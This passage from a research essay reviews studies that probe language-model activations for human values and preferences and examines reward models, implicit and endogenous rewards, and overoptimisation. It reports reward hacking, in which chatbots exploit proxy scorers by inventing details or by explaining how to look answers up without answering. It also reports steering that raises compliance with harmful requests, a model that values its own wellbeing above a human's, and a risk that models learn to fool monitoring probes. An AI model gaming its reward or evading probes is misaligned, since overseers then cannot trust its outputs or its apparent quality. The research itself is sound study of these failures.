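- what the model itself would choose, such as writing a road-safety leaflet rather than a phishing email
- how well the model expects to do, such as whether the buckle it is designing will work.

The single-model design needs a variable for what people value. Raters' preferences are evidence of this, but they also reflect whatever makes a reply look good. The model's own choices and its estimates of success are facts about the AI, so they would help this design only if the AI's goals already matched people's, or if the network represented people's goals in the same way as the AI's.

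### What a probe measures

Most of these studies use linear probes. Let h be the activations at one layer of the network while it reads a text. The probe computes

score = w · h + b

and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the scores match a set of labels. The weights also define a direction in the space of activations. Researchers can *steer* the network by adding some of that direction to its activations as it runs, then checking whether its output changes.

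A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain the information. Successful steering shows that changing the activations changes the output. Neither shows that the network uses the information when nobody alters its activations. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) distinguish these three claims in *Opening LLM Judges* and say that their study of 64 models supports the first two but not the third.

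A probe's accuracy can also mislead when most items have the same label. *GYROval* (2026) trained probes to recover labels on two cultural scales, one running from obedient to emancipative values and the other from sacred to secular. On the first scale, a probe of the model Gemma 2 9B got 58 of 60 items right (96.7%), but 90% of the items had the same label, so always giving that label would have got 54 right. On the second scale, the probe's accuracy was lower, at 93.3%, but the result is much stronger because the most common label covered just 63.3% of the items.

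### Wellbeing and named values

*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, from the safety research organisation FAR AI, was an early attempt to find what people value. It used about 23,000 pairs of everyday scenarios, such as buying a toothbrush with soft bristles and buying one that hurts your gums. People had judged which of each pair a typical American would find more pleasant.

The researchers fed the scenarios to language models that had not been trained on these judgements. They then used principal component analysis, which needs no labels, to find the line along which the activations varied most. They used labels only afterwards, to decide which end of the line meant "pleasant". With the best model and prompt, using this line alone, they identified the more pleasant scenario 73.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An older model, BERT-large, reached 74.6% after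 training on all the labelled examples.

This is encouraging for Wentworth's hope that predictors form simple embeddings of human values, but there are reasons for caution. The 73.7% is the best result from many combinations, and a prompt that helped one model often hurt another. Two of the seven prompts were claims of the form "S is more pleasant than T", so the line might separate true claims from false ones. It might also separate cheerful wording from gloomy wording. The researchers did not steer any model along the line. Pleasantness is also only a small part of what people value, since a driver can find a seat belt unpleasant and still want to survive the trip.

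In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) looked for ten named values, including equality, courage, curiosity and rest, in six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o write descriptions of each value and score every word for relevance, then trained one probe per value on those scores. The probes also detected values in stories that never named them. For example, if a model represents curiosity, the curiosity probe should detect it in a story about children who spend hours deciphering an old diary. Steering along a probe's direction changed which values the model identified in an event and which of two actions it chose, but not how it judged abstract descriptions.

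This is better evidence than the wellbeing study provides, because the probes worked on new kinds of text and steering had an effect. But the probes detect whether a text is about courage or equality, not how much anyone cares about it. The labels also came from another language model, GPT-4o, so they record what it associates with each value.

Researchers have begun to use such probes as measuring tools. *Model vs. User* (2026) tracks ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory through long conversations. About 82–84% of the time, its probes rank a text that expresses a value above one that doesn't.

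### What raters prefer

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) used probes on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models to tell the replies that raters chose from the ones they rejected. Some were *pretrained* models, which have learned only to predict text and so are close to the pure predictor that the single-model design starts from. Accuracy levelled off at around 60% on HH-RLHF, a dataset of people's choices between two replies from an AI assistant, and passed 75% on another dataset, Nectar.

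The signal passed two checks. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the difference between the average activations for chosen and rejected replies disappeared. A probe on Llama 2, which came out four months before Nectar and so could not have memorised it, reached 78.3%. However, GPT-4 ranked the replies in Nectar, so the higher figures measure how well the probe predicts another AI's judgement.

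The ceiling on a probe's accuracy on HH-RLHF is probably higher than the rate at which its annotators agree with one another, about 63%, which Galatolo and Beloucif treat as a ceiling that the probe has nearly reached. If each annotator independently matches the majority's taste 75.5% of the time, two annotators will agree 63% of the time (0.755² + 0.245² ≈ 0.63). But a probe that had learned the majority's taste perfectly would match a single annotator's labels 75.5% of the time. On a different dataset, Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes beat human agreement, by 75.6% to 64.6%.

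Training a model to please one group of raters may also make other people's preferences harder to read from its activations. In pretrained models, the average activations for chosen and rejected replies were clearly separated on PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people with many cultural backgrounds. After the models' usual training as assistants, that gap shrank or vanished, although the same training widened the gap on the standard datasets by up to 40%. This evidence comes mainly from plots of the activations, but it suggests that engineers should look for human preferences in a model before training it as an assistant.

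### How 95% became 65%

The most instructive of these studies is *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026), which its author had to correct. Kirin studied Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model that runs the same layers four times for each word or part of a word. The first version reported that a small network, the evaluator, used Ouro's activations to pick the preferred reply in HH-RLHF 95.2% of the time. A linear probe's accuracy was 84.5%. The corrected figures are 64.7% and 61.5%, and a different mistake produced each of the original numbers.

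The evaluator takes two replies in order and gives a positive score if it rates the first one higher. Kirin had always tested it with the preferred reply first, and the evaluator had learned to favour whichever reply came first by an average of 1.26 points. If it wrongly scored a pair −0.8 on content alone, adding 1.26 would raise the score to 0.46, and the test would count it as correct. When Kirin put the preferred reply second, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 19.2%. Averaging over the two orders cancels the bias and gives an accuracy of 64.7%.

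Many of the linear probe's test examples were reversed copies of its training examples. The probe reads the difference between the activations for two replies, and Kirin had entered every pair twice, once as preferred minus rejected and once with the sign reversed, then split the data at random. A linear probe that has memorised an example automatically gets its reversed copy right. With both copies of each pair on the same side of the split, accuracy was 61.5%. An interim correction had given 56.5%, which was too low because the software had cut off the ends of long conversations, where the two replies differ. About 8% of the pairs therefore looked identical.

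The remaining signal is weak, but it reflects more than a preference for long replies. Picking the longer reply is correct 51.8% of the time, and a rule that combines length with the overall size of the activations reaches 52.9%.

Kirin had also claimed that Ouro represents preference only as a comparison between replies. That would be awkward for the single-model design, whose planner has to give each forecast a score of its own. The corrected evidence doesn't support the claim. A linear probe cannot test it, since

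w · (h₁ − h₂) = w · h₁ − w · h₂

so any score for the comparison is also the difference between two separate scores. Small nonlinear networks can test it. One that scored each reply separately was right 64.9% of the time, and one that read both together was right 65.6% of the time, too small a difference to settle the question.

On other data, probes can seem to find far more information than the model's answers reflect. Mukherjee and Sitaram used a benchmark designed so that the better-looking answer is the worse one. The verdicts of 50 models matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, while probes of the same models reached 84.6%. But always picking the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for shuffled labels, so the models did contain relevant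 information that their verdicts didn't reflect. On HH-RLHF, though, the probes scored 55.5%, while the verdicts, averaged over both answer orders, scored 58.2%.

### Utilities from forced choices

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured the preferences of 23 language models over a set of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each question presented two outcomes and asked which the model preferred. The researchers asked each question in both orders, which removes the kind of order bias that affected Kirin's evaluator.

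They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks x 84% of the time. If each variance is 2, it picks x only 69% of the time. The formula resembles the Boltzmann rule, except that the noise follows a bell curve and can be larger for some outcomes than for others.

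The formula fitted the preferences of larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, where the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Linear probes could also predict the utilities from the activations, and in larger models the probes predicted preferences nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. This suggests the models compute something like a utility for each outcome.

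These utilities are not human values. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the models have value systems of their own. The consistency suggests that something stable produces the answers, but this evidence is only behavioural, and a model playing a consistent character could give the same answers.

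### A preference direction that follows the character

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) investigate that possibility in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. A language model can play many characters, or *personas*, and the helpful assistant is its default. The researchers had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between tasks from a pool of 6,000, used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit utilities to their choices, and trained a linear probe to predict those utilities.

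On new tasks, the probe's scores correlated with the utilities at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. When the researchers left whole topics out of training, the correlations were 0.834 and 0.872. The scores might reflect only the subject of the task, so the researchers trained another probe on a *text encoder*, a separate network that turns the wording into numbers but doesn't make the choices. That probe did worse for both models.

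The researchers then told Gemma to play Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty for its own sake, and compared the scores for harmful and harmless replies.

| Probe | Harmful minus harmless, as the assistant | Harmful minus harmless, as Damien Kross |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The scores changed with the character Gemma was playing. If the direction represented what people value, or what raters approve of, cruelty should have scored badly for every character. The gap changed sign only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the activations at the end of the reply. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's request in both models, the gap narrowed but kept its sign.

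When the researchers steered Gemma by adding the direction to the words of one task and subtracting it from the words of another, the chance of Gemma choosing the first task rose to about 99%. Reversing the signs lowered it to about 1%, and random directions had no effect. The same method did not work on Qwen, so the evidence for Qwen is only correlational. Steering Gemma's whole prompt towards "preferred" also raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, which is another reason not to mistake this direction for human values.

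Gilg and colleagues also trained Qwen on sadistic text, rather than describing a character in the prompt. The probe from the default assistant then had a correlation of −0.10 with the new utilities. A probe that works for characters in prompts can therefore fail when training changes the model, the case that would matter most to someone monitoring an AI for bad values. The probe's direction also isn't unique, since several unrelated directions predicted the choices about equally well.

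Directions for ethics and truth can also change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 3 to separate ethical answers from unethical ones and true answers from false ones (*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, 2026). When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, both probes gave the wrong sign. They suggest that the probes may have been tracking which answer the model represented as correct behaviour in the situation.

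After retraining with added opposite-day examples, the truth probe still reversed during role-play, this time on questions related to the conversation. Its readings of basic science facts stayed roughly the same. Replaying a script written by another model was enough to cause the reversal. A science-fiction story that the prompt clearly presented as a story had much less effect.

A direction that seems to represent "good" may also represent "yes". Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported 175 statements on subjects such as abortion. They found the direction along which its activations varied most, and separately found a direction for true and false statements about alphabetical order. Readings along the two directions had a correlation of 0.995. Steering along the first direction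 could make the model say that "ice" comes before "house" alphabetically and defend the answer by claiming that "i" comes before "h". Gilg and colleagues' probe also separated true statements from false ones, although they had trained it only on choices between tasks.

The persona results still give some reason for optimism. To predict what different people will do, a network needs a variable for "what this person wants" whose value depends on the person, so a probe reading that changes with the persona is partly what Wentworth's design requires. In one test, Gilg and colleagues changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography, for example from finding talks on AI dull to finding them fascinating. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the probe's score rose more for the task that matched the changed sentence than for any of the other 49 tasks.

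But the model was given the biography as its own, whereas a planner for the driver would need the driver's wants while the model was describing the driver from outside. The sharing between characters was also limited. For Damien Kross, the assistant's probe had a correlation of 0.243 with the character's utilities, which accounts for about 6% of their variation. That is still better than the correlation of −0.146 from assuming that Kross wants what the assistant wants.

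### A sense of being on track

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) use "value" in the reinforcement-learning sense of expected future reward. They looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B that represents how likely the model's current approach is to succeed.

The researchers wrote 300 conversations with the help of another model. In each, a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. The researchers took a paragraph written just after the player had discovered the rule, and subtracted Qwen's average activations before the text that satisfied the rule, such as the dash, from its average activations after it. They averaged this difference over all the conversations to get the direction. It almost perfectly separated activations before that text from activations after it for rules that the researchers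 had not used to build it.

Steering Qwen towards high value made it less likely to change course on competition mathematics problems and more likely to say that its answer would be right. Steering towards low value had the opposite effects. When Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of Qwen to pick a particular word from a list, that word had the highest value reading of the options in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%. But raising the value reading for a word in the user's list didn't make the model choose it more often. The researchers infer that the value direction reflects the model's confidence in its own progress rather than how desirable something is.

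The highest and lowest readings show how far this direction is from human values. Among 55,000 prompts from real users, those with the highest readings included requests to extract a number from a passage and put it in a set format. Those with the lowest included "is Taiwan China?", a question on which many people hold strong values and which an assistant is unlikely to answer with clear success. The reading measures expected success, not what the success is for, so an AI that pursued this direction as a goal would also be treating means as ends.

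*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* found something similar by rewarding and punishing models in a maze without any emotional associations. The direction extracted for punishment promoted words for failure and aligned with negative emotions, and steering with it made the models give negative reports about themselves. The researchers argue that such a representation exists before reinforcement learning, which then uses it.

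Anthropic has also reported 171 representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that influence what it writes. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) considers this partial evidence that the model has working equivalents of emotions, but finds no sign of the shifts in attention, decision speed and motivation that emotions cause in animals. All three lines of work concern the AI's own state, not what a person wants.

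### Has any study found human values?

No study has yet found a representation of human values that is clearly distinct from approval and from the model's persona. Zhang and colleagues come closest. Steering along their probes for human values affects decisions, but the probes measure which value a text is about. Gilg and colleagues' result for Gemma is the strongest evidence for a variable that works like a preference, but that variable describes whichever character the model is playing. None of these studies tested directly for a separate variable for what people want, so researchers may still find one.

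Such a test could start from a pretrained model and short stories about drivers. The stories would vary several things independently:

- whether the driver wants to stay alive
- whether the driver thinks seat belts work
- what the driver says about safety
- whether a typical rater would approve of the driver
- whether the narrator is kind or, like Damien Kross, cruel.

Researchers would train a probe to read what the driver wants, test it on new combinations, and compare the results with those from a text encoder. If the reading changed with the narrator, the probe would have found the narrator's attitude, and if it changed with the rater's opinion, it would have found approval. They would then steer the model along the probe's direction and check that belt use rises only among drivers who trust the belt, which would indicate a want rather than a habit.

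A probe that passed would be much better evidence for the single-model design than anything published so far. But the story writers would have decided what each driver wanted, and nobody can label real drivers that way. Engineers would have checked the concept only on fictional people and would have to trust the network to apply it to real ones.

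## What do reward models show about where values should sit?

Chatbot developers train a reward model on people's judgements, then train the chatbot to score well on it, without first finding human values inside a network. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that developers have to infer a reward from data because writing has no equivalent of winning a game.

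### How developers build a reward model

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, describe the usual recipe:

1. Take a language model and add a *scoring head*, which is a list of weights u. The score of an answer y to a prompt x is r(x, y) = u · h(x, y), where h(x, y) stands for the model's activations after reading both.
2. Collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one the rater chose.
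3. Adjust u, and usually the rest of the network too, to reduce the average of

loss = −ln σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Suppose two replies to "Do I need a seat belt for a short trip?" score 1.5 and 0.5. The model then predicts that a rater will choose the first with probability σ(1) = 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the rater does so and 1.31 if the rater chooses the other.

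This is the Boltzmann rule for two options, with β set to 1 for every rater. It treats all raters as equally careful and their mistakes as noise. If 73% of raters choose a reply because it sounds confident, training adds one point of reward for sounding confident. The theorems on misspecified rationality models therefore apply to chatbots too.

A standard reward model has elements of both designs. Its scoring head has the same form as a linear probe and reads latent variables that the network formed while learning to predict text. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) gives this as the reason for starting from a language model, which already has the understanding of meaning that the task requires. The loss, however, is a hand-written rationality model, and about the crudest one available.

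### What the base model contributes

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that a reward model's values depend on the language model it was built from as well as on the preference data. They gave ten leading reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked the scores of possible one-word answers. Models built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high ranks to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". Models built on Meta's Llama favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills". The underlying language models differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words, even before they were trained as assistants.

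To rule out other causes, the researchers trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed until about a third of the way through training on 77,000 pairs, then stopped shrinking. With a different dataset, the gap closed after roughly 100,000 pairs, but a similar gap remained between models built on Alibaba's Qwen and the other two.

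A reward model's values come partly from the raters and partly from what its base model learned from text. This helps if the base model learned something true about people that the raters' choices don't show. But Gemma and Llama differ on how "love" compares with "freedom", so at most one can be accurate for the same population of raters, and the training pairs rarely compare the two directly.

### Rewards from a model's own probabilities

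A developer can also do without the scoring head. In the usual method, the chatbot's policy π learns to maximise

average r(x, y) − λ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the chatbot before this training and λ sets the penalty for moving away from it. For any reward function, the best policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y)/λ ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is another Boltzmann rule, weighted by how likely each answer was to begin with. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

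r(x, y) = λ ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + λ ln Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when the loss compares two answers. We can therefore put the log-ratio into the loss and train the chatbot directly on the pairs. Rafailov and colleagues introduced this method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), in 2023. The log-ratio is called an *implicit* reward, to distinguish it from the *explicit* reward that a separate head outputs. If λ is 0.1 and training has made the chosen answer 20 times as likely as before and the rejected one half as likely, their implicit rewards differ by 0.1 × ln 40, or about 0.37.

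Christian and colleagues applied the same formula to Gemma and Llama, neither of which was trained from the other, to find the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. They weighted each word by its probability so that words neither model would use didn't dominate. "Freedom" ranked highest and "Love" second lowest, just above a piece of formatting.

### Why implicit reward models generalise worse

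Explicit and implicit reward models can share the same starting network, data and loss, yet several groups found that implicit models rank unfamiliar answers less accurately. One proposed explanation was that implicit models have a harder task because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them.

Razin and colleagues prove that this explanation is wrong. A language model can learn to score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ without making correct answers more than exp(δ/λ) times as likely. With a margin of 0.3 and λ = 0.1, that factor is about 20. A model that started with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer can therefore learn to recognise correct answers reliably and still have only about a 20-in-a-billion chance of writing one.

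They confirmed this with a puzzle that asks for a route visiting every point of a network once and returning to the start. Such routes are hard to find but easy to check. On new puzzles, the implicit model picked the valid route 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model (98.0%). However, the implicit model never produced a valid route itself.

Their own explanation is that implicit models depend more on the exact words. Consider one training step on a pair in which the rater chose "Always buckle up". If the network's activations stay fixed and only the final layer changes, the explicit score of some new answer changes in proportion to

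h(new) · ( h(chosen) − h(rejected) )

"Wear your belt every time" has similar activations to the chosen answer, so its score goes up as well.

For an implicit model, the change in reward is a sum over pairs of *tokens* (words or word fragments), with one from the new answer and one from a training answer. Similar activations raise the reward when the two tokens are the same, but can lower it when the tokens differ and either could have replaced the other. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, so making "Always" more likely takes probability away from "Wear". Training can therefore lower the reward of an answer that means the same as the one the rater chose.

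In a simplified setting where the activations are fixed and every answer is a single token, they prove that an implicit reward model does no better than guessing between two tokens that were not in the training data. Training never changes the relative probability of those tokens, so their implicit rewards stay tied. An explicit model eventually ranks correctly every pair that the best separating line through the training activations would.

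The experiments dropped both simplifications. In one, Razin and colleagues wrote four replies agreeing with a statement and four disagreeing, and trained models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of model were perfect on the original replies. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. This is far worse than guessing, so training had pushed the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

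They then trained both kinds on larger datasets, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Reworded or translated chat answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | New maths examples | 97.1% | 97.2% |
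| Maths | Maths answers from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did better when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. Ordinary chat tests follow the same pattern, because new examples tend to express familiar ideas in different words. Razin and colleagues also tested two other possible causes, the activations partway through an answer and the comparison with π_ref, and neither explained the gap.

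When chat-trained models were tested on maths and code, though, the implicit reward models did ten points better, and the paper leaves the reason to future work. This exception matters for value learning because a scorer that learned about seat belts from chat must handle new wording every day, but an AI that designs cars would face a new subject. The evidence for reading a score from activations is strong for new wording but weak for new subjects.

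### Is there a reward inside every language model?

DPO still needs people's choices as training data. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that any model trained to predict text already contains a reward function, which they call the *endogenous reward*. If so, the single-model design would not require searching for the right variable. They derive this reward by treating writing as a series of actions, where the state s is the text so far and the action a is the next token.

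1. Assume that the writers choose tokens by the Boltzmann rule, so that the probability of a is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). Here Q is the long-run value of the token, and α plays the part of 1/β.
2. IRL then looks for the Q that makes the observed text most likely.
3. Training a language model also makes the observed text most likely. It does so by adjusting the *logits*, the raw numbers that the network converts into probabilities. The logits are therefore a solution for Q.
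4. The long-run value of a token is its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. Subtracting that second part, a step called the *inverse soft Bellman operator*, leaves the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′), where V(s′) = α log Σ exp( Q(s′, a′)/α )

Here s′ is the text with the new token added. Adding up the rewards over a whole answer makes all the V terms cancel except the first:

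reward of the answer = α log π(answer | prompt) + V(prompt)

The endogenous reward of an answer is its log-probability plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives a similar equivalence with inverse reinforcement learning for models that learn from example answers.

The mathematics is sound, but the result is less surprising than it looks because it is a shaped version of Rawat and Rust's "trivial estimator", which rewards people for doing whatever they usually do. The token-by-token rewards also aren't unique, because adding a constant to all the logits in one state changes the rewards without changing any prediction.

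Behaviour doesn't determine the writers' true reward, so Li and colleagues instead prove that the endogenous reward ranks two answers almost as the true reward would, provided the network imitates the writers closely. The error in the predicted preference is at most αHε/2, where H is the length of the answer in tokens and ε is the network's largest error in any log-probability. With α = 1 and a 200-token answer, an ε of 0.01 makes this bound 1, which is already the largest possible error.

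The experiments are more encouraging. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers, the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 70.2%. The best of four trained reward models scored 70.1%, and the best method that prompted the same Qwen model to judge the answers scored 64.6%. The advantage over the trained models came from chat, where the endogenous reward scored 84.7% and the best trained model 71.2%. In each of maths, code and safety, at least one trained model beat it. On the hardest pairs, the endogenous reward scored 49.4%, about chance.

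Qwen's developers had already trained this version as an assistant, so its probabilities reflect what they wanted an assistant to say. These results therefore don't show that the reward came from predicting text.

The reward also depends on the prompt. With a prompt describing an academic setting, it matched 76.9% of academic preferences. With one describing entertainment, it matched 72.1% of entertainment preferences but only 30.4% of academic ones. Li and colleagues see this as a way to personalise AI. Gilg and colleagues found a preference direction that similarly changed with the character the model was playing.

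### Are the writers experts?

The argument depends on step 1. Li and colleagues assume in their theorems that the text comes from an expert who chooses optimally for the true reward, apart from Boltzmann noise. This is a reasonable approximation for a few thousand carefully written answers, but a poor one for the web, where people repeat misconceptions, tell jokes and advertise.

Suppose that 70% of forum replies say you don't need a seat belt for a short trip, and 30% say you do. With α = 1, the first reply gets a reward 0.85 higher than the second. The gap is the same for the careless driver if we assume the driver simply likes going without a belt. Using the endogenous reward means automatically interpreting every poster this way, and treating millions of writers with different aims as one noisy expert with a single aim.

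*LC-ERD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls a related problem "mimetic bias", meaning the reward favours likely text over true text. The paper keeps the assumption that logits are long-run values, but steers training towards patterns shared by sampled solutions whose final results pass a check. That check adds information about correctness that probability alone doesn't provide.

Training on the endogenous reward can still help. When Li and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model's average score on five maths tests rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. But the reward could produce this gain without containing any values, because the policy that maximises log-probability always gives the most probable answer. If a model gets a problem right in 40% of attempts and gives each wrong answer less often than that, this policy would get it right every time.

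Writing rarely has one right answer, so the same pressure makes it formulaic. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a writing model on a simple version of this reward, the log-probability of each token. With AI models as judges, the trained model beat ordinary fine-tuning on eight of nine scores, but its text became more predictable and less varied. The researchers then added a bonus for tokens that fine-tuning on good writing had made more likely, which raised all nine scores above those from the plain reward. Like DPO's implicit reward, the bonus is a log-ratio between a model after training and the same model before it. Its information about quality comes from people's choice of which writing to train on.

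### Training against an internal feature

The endogenous reward uses a network's outputs. Another option is to find a useful feature among its activations and reward the model for producing it. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) reports that the activations of ordinary language models contain usable reward signals about their reasoning, and that these signals generalize well across subjects. The danger is that the model will learn to produce the feature without the thing it stands for.

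In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tested this on hallucinations, the fluent but false claims that language models make. They used Gemma-3-12B-IT and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers.

1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, marked the factual claims in Gemma's answers as supported or hallucinated. Probes on Gemma's activations learned to find the claims and predict these labels.
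2. When the probes flagged a claim, Gemma had to maintain it, retract it or correct it.
3. Gemini graded examples of these responses, and two more probes learned to predict the grades, one for retractions and one for corrections.
4. Reinforcement learning rewarded Gemma according to the relevant probe, multiplied by ratings for legibility and for staying on topic.

In step 4, the probes ran on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the new text, so training could change what the model wrote but not the network probed for the feature.

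The complete system cut hallucinations by 58%. Gemma making fewer false claims accounted for 10 points, and successful retractions and corrections accounted for 13. The other 35 came from inserting the retractions and corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which reduced false claims in the rest of the answer. The 58% also relied on generating 32 responses to each flagged claim and using the one the probes rated best. The original Gemma, with the same monitoring and insertions but no reinforcement learning, achieved a little over half of that reduction.

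When choosing from 256 responses, selecting by probe gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than selecting by Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. Computing the rewards with probes for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini with web search.

Prasad and colleagues also checked whether the features had stayed valid:

- Gemini's grades of the retractions and corrections improved during training, and the share of successful corrections was still rising at the last step, number 360. If Gemma had only learned to fool the probes, those grades should have stalled.
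- The reward probes chose equally successful responses when they read the trained model's activations instead of the frozen copy's, though the researchers checked only one training run.
- Gemma hadn't cut its errors by saying less. It made an average of 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before.

This is good evidence that the features survived a moderate amount of training. However, the final evaluation used the same grader, prompts and tools as the training labels. The researchers audited the grades by hand, but if Gemini consistently makes a particular mistake, the probes could learn it and the evaluation could miss it. They also think it plausible that more optimisation would make fooling the probes easier than being accurate. The feature was factual accuracy, which Gemini can check by looking things up, but no grader could check a driver's values that way.

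### Gains that are not real

During training, a chatbot's answers also gradually move away from the kind its reward model learned from, so the reward model has to extrapolate (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*). Past some point, the reward model's score keeps rising but the answers stop improving, which researchers call *overoptimisation*.

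Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of the rise is real. They took two much larger reward models as the standard of true quality and used them to label pairs of answers. They trained small reward models, the *proxies*, on these pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and then trained chatbots with 1 to 2 billion parameters against the proxies for 600 steps. With all the scores on a common scale,

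share of the gain that is not real = 1 − (gain in true quality / gain in proxy score)

The share was between 41% and 66%. Wang, Du and colleagues also asked the chatbots ordinary factual questions and questions about studies, towns and companies that don't exist.

| Chatbot | Proxy built on | Gain that is not real | Invents details | Doesn't answer factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | – | – | 83% | 10% |
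| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 17% | 67% |
| Llama, before training | – | – | 95% | 21% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 100% | 10% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 30% | 98% |

The two proxies were trained on the same pairs, and each chose the better answer in 79.8% of new pairs, but chatbots trained against them developed opposite faults. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident detail, so its chatbots made things up. The Llama proxy gave higher scores to a show of diligence, so its chatbots explained how to look up an answer instead of giving it. Neither proxy could check facts. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs is therefore a poor predictor of which of its flaws a chatbot will learn to exploit.

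Raters' mistakes can't explain the gap, because the models that defined true quality also labelled the training pairs. The proxies had not learned enough from those pairs. In a separate test, the researchers drew 64 answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score. The share of the apparent gain in quality that wasn't real fell from 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs to 25% with 20,000 pairs and 17% with 80,000.

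True quality also leveled off instead of collapsing, which the researchers attribute to the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. But the chatbots were very small by current standards, and "true quality" was measured by two other reward models. Separate AI judges agreed with those models on about 86% of pairs.

### Scorer or feature?

Prasad and colleagues' internal feature still worked after training, whereas about half of the gain on Wang, Du and colleagues' separate scorers didn't reflect real improvement. This doesn't show that internal features withstand optimisation better, because the two studies differ in almost everything else. Prasad and colleagues rewarded factual accuracy, using labels from Gemini with web search. Wang, Du and colleagues rewarded general quality, using scorers that couldn't check facts, and the worst faults they found were factual. A separate reward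 model trained on Gemini's labels might have held up equally well.

None of these studies trained the same model against both kinds of reward. Prasad and colleagues compared their probes with Gemma's written verdicts, not with a trained reward model. Razin and colleagues compared explicit and implicit rewards by their accuracy on fixed pairs, without training a chatbot against either. Li and colleagues compared the endogenous reward with trained reward models in the same way. So we don't know which kind of reward holds up better under equal optimization pressure.

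Prasad and colleagues argue that a large reward model can fit limited data in many wrong ways, and that a small probe on existing features has fewer ways to go wrong. But a probe can score only what the network already represents, while a reward model can reshape its features to fit the labels. Wang, Du and colleagues found that more labels helped a great deal. The two methods are also similar, since an explicit reward model is roughly a probe that developers train together with the network underneath it.

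A fair test would build a probe and a reward model from the same starting network and labels. It would then train a copy of the same chatbot against each until both copies had moved equally far from the original, and have an independent judge measure the real gain. I expect the labels to matter more than where the scorer sits. If the people labelling belts as "fastened" can't tell a dummy clip from a real buckle, an AI could learn to use dummy clips under either kind of reward.

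## Can one system use both?

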